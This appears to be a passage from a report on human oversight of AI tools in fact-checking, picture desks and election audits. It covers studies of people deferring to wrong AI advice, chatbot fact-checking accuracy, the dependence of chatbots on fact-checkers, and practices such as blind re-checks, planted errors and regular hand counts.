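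The findings probably apply better to picture desks than to ballot counts. A picture editor, like the doctors, looks through many images for something rare, and may look less carefully after getting used to a detector that points it out. Reading a name on a ballot is easier, and most counters do it for only a few days every year or two, so they have little practice to lose. An election office is more likely to lose the knowledge of how to organise a count, including how to list the batches, train temporary workers and settle disputes over unclear marks. Often only a few permanent employees have that knowledge, so staff turnover is probably a greater danger than lack of practice. There seems to be no comparable before-and-after study of fact-checkers or ballot counters.

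### Accepting the software's answer

Even experienced people can go along with a wrong answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside each. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. On those cases, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped considerably, but the very experienced radiologists still got most of these cases wrong. People may defer to other people in much the same way. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

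*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit uncertainty when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, chosen so that the AI would nearly always be wrong. In one experiment that did not pay participants for accuracy, access to the AI reduced "I don't know" answers from 17% to 1% and correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence more than doubled.

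Paying participants ten cents for a correct answer and taking ten cents for a wrong one helped somewhat. They consulted the AI less often, and their correct answers rose from 10% to 17%, still well below the 33% that paid participants managed without it. In the last experiment, where participants saw the AI's advice without asking for it, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake. The questions were film trivia chosen to make the AI fail, so these results don't measure how often AI misleads newsrooms. But "we can't tell" is often the right verdict on a photograph, and an editor who stops giving it will also stop enquiring further.

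*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) provides similar evidence from a small study in which participants used an automatic checker to help them check claims in data-driven articles. On misleading claims, the checker got 12 of 29 verdicts right and the participants got 15 right. Leaving the final decision to a person therefore improved the results only slightly, though the whole comparison used just six claims.

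How a tool presents its answer affects how much people rely on it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people who saw an AI-written explanation relied more on the AI's answer and noticed fewer of its errors, while those who saw passages from the source relied less on the AI. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues had 208 people judge an AI's fact-checks with the underlying documents one click away. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. In a trial run, people read the documents so closely that they often ignored the AI, and the researchers had to redesign the task. Links to outside sites seem to work less well. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened a source only 22–28% of the time.

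### What chatbots take from fact-checkers

Chatbots also depend on human checkers, because much of their information about a disputed claim comes from someone who investigated it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, measured how much this helps. They had the 15 models in the Stanford test predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given each claim, and scored the predictions with macro F1. For each rating, this measure combines the share of the model's uses of it that were correct with the share of claims PolitiFact gave that rating that the model identified. It then averages the six results, and a perfect model scores 1.

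Ordinary models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average, though one scored slightly lower than its ordinary version. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's models, which rarely cited a source. DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of the PolitiFact articles that best matched each claim. This raised scores by an average of 233%, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

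DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by reasoning. Their experiment can't fully support this, because every summary the models were given ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The retrieval system put the right summary among the first three at least 96% of the time, so a model could score well by copying the rating. Even without the summaries, the two GPT search models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 44% and 46% of their answers. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones would probably do better unaided.

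Full Fact tested chatbots before a fact-check existed and again after it had published one. Its reporters recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all identified a fake picture of a broken aeroplane window as real. All three gave the correct answer after Full Fact published its article.

The articles did not always help. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's work to correct their answers about an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models kept calling it real. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

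Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors it found don't give an error rate. OpenAI objected that the charity had used the developer interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the pictures themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. By then, Gemini could probably draw on the published fact-checks, so the retest doesn't show how it would have answered without them.

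### Could chatbots undermine their own sources?

Chatbots could weaken the fact-checkers they depend on. When a chatbot repeats a fact-checker's finding, the reader may never visit the fact-checker's site. If the fact-checker then loses income and publishes less, the chatbot has less to draw on when the next false claim appears.

There is good evidence for the first half of the loop but little for the second. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 2.9% of organisations had a formal agreement with an AI company, while 62.8% let AI companies' programs collect their articles, so most seem to supply chatbots without payment. But their audiences have mostly grown, and about 80% of their revenue comes from grants and Meta, not from readers. Chatbots are more likely to hurt them if a foundation or platform decides that software now does the job well enough than if readers leave.

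If that happened, the decline could be hard to see. Suppose a chatbot is right about 90% of claims that someone has already checked and 60% of the others. If fact-checkers cover half of all claims, the chatbot is right 75% of the time. If their coverage falls to 40%, its accuracy falls only to 72%. It would still score 90% on a test built from fact-checkers' archives, because the archives contain only claims that somebody checked.

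Better models could weaken the loop by doing more of the research in public records. Someone would still have to find out what isn't in any record yet, such as whether a council really put up a poster.

### When software frees people for harder work

Software could do the routine work and leave people more time for difficult cases, but any time saved so far has not made up for the cuts, since the surveyed fact-checking organisations covered fewer topics in 2025. More than half of them have built AI into their work, most often for research and translation. The share publishing in more than one language rose from 52.5% to 60.6% in a year. Only 5.8% expect AI to take the lead in their work over the next three years, down from 12.9%.

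AI may be most useful to beginners. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found a polyp in 39.5% of examinations with AI, compared with 31.9% before they used it. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. An election office full of new staff might benefit similarly. Automated work can also be good enough to use directly. Li and Bakker found that raters judged AI-written Community Notes slightly more helpful than human ones.

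People who review only the cases that the software flags as uncertain will miss the errors it makes with high confidence. When Georgia's county staff review doubtful images, for example, they don't see ballots that the scanner and the audit software both misread in the same way. Human checkers therefore also need a random sample of the cases the software didn't flag.

### Keeping people able to check

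Regular hand counts keep workers and procedures ready. Georgia's new audit law requires them after general elections, which gives workers better practice than reading a training manual. A county not chosen in the random draw could run a drill on ballots from an old election.

A blind re-check, in which the reviewer records an answer before seeing the software's, protects against deference. Georgia does this in its hand counts by withholding the machine totals from the counters until they have finished. It can also work with a small sample. If a detector is wrong about 1% of the pictures it is confident about, a blind re-check of 300 of them has about a 95% chance of including at least one error, although the reviewer still has to recognise it.

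An organisation can also plant errors to measure how alert its reviewers are. Suppose a newsroom adds 60 wrong verdicts to those its reviewers check, and they catch 45, or 75%. If they also find 30 real errors at the same rate, there were probably about 40 in total, and about ten were missed. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, this estimate of missed errors is too low. Election offices should plant errors only in copies kept separate from the official count, because test data is easily mistaken for real data, as when Barrow County reported results from test ballots in 2024.

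All of this takes paid time. In the Brennan Center's survey, 80% of officials said their budgets would have to grow over the next five years, and more than one in five said a budget request had been denied. Software contracts could include money for human checks, to pay a reserve of former election workers or fact-checkers who practise every year. A tenth of Georgia's $1.5 million contract for its 2024 image audit would have paid for 7,500 hours of work at $20 an hour, or about 47 hours for each county.
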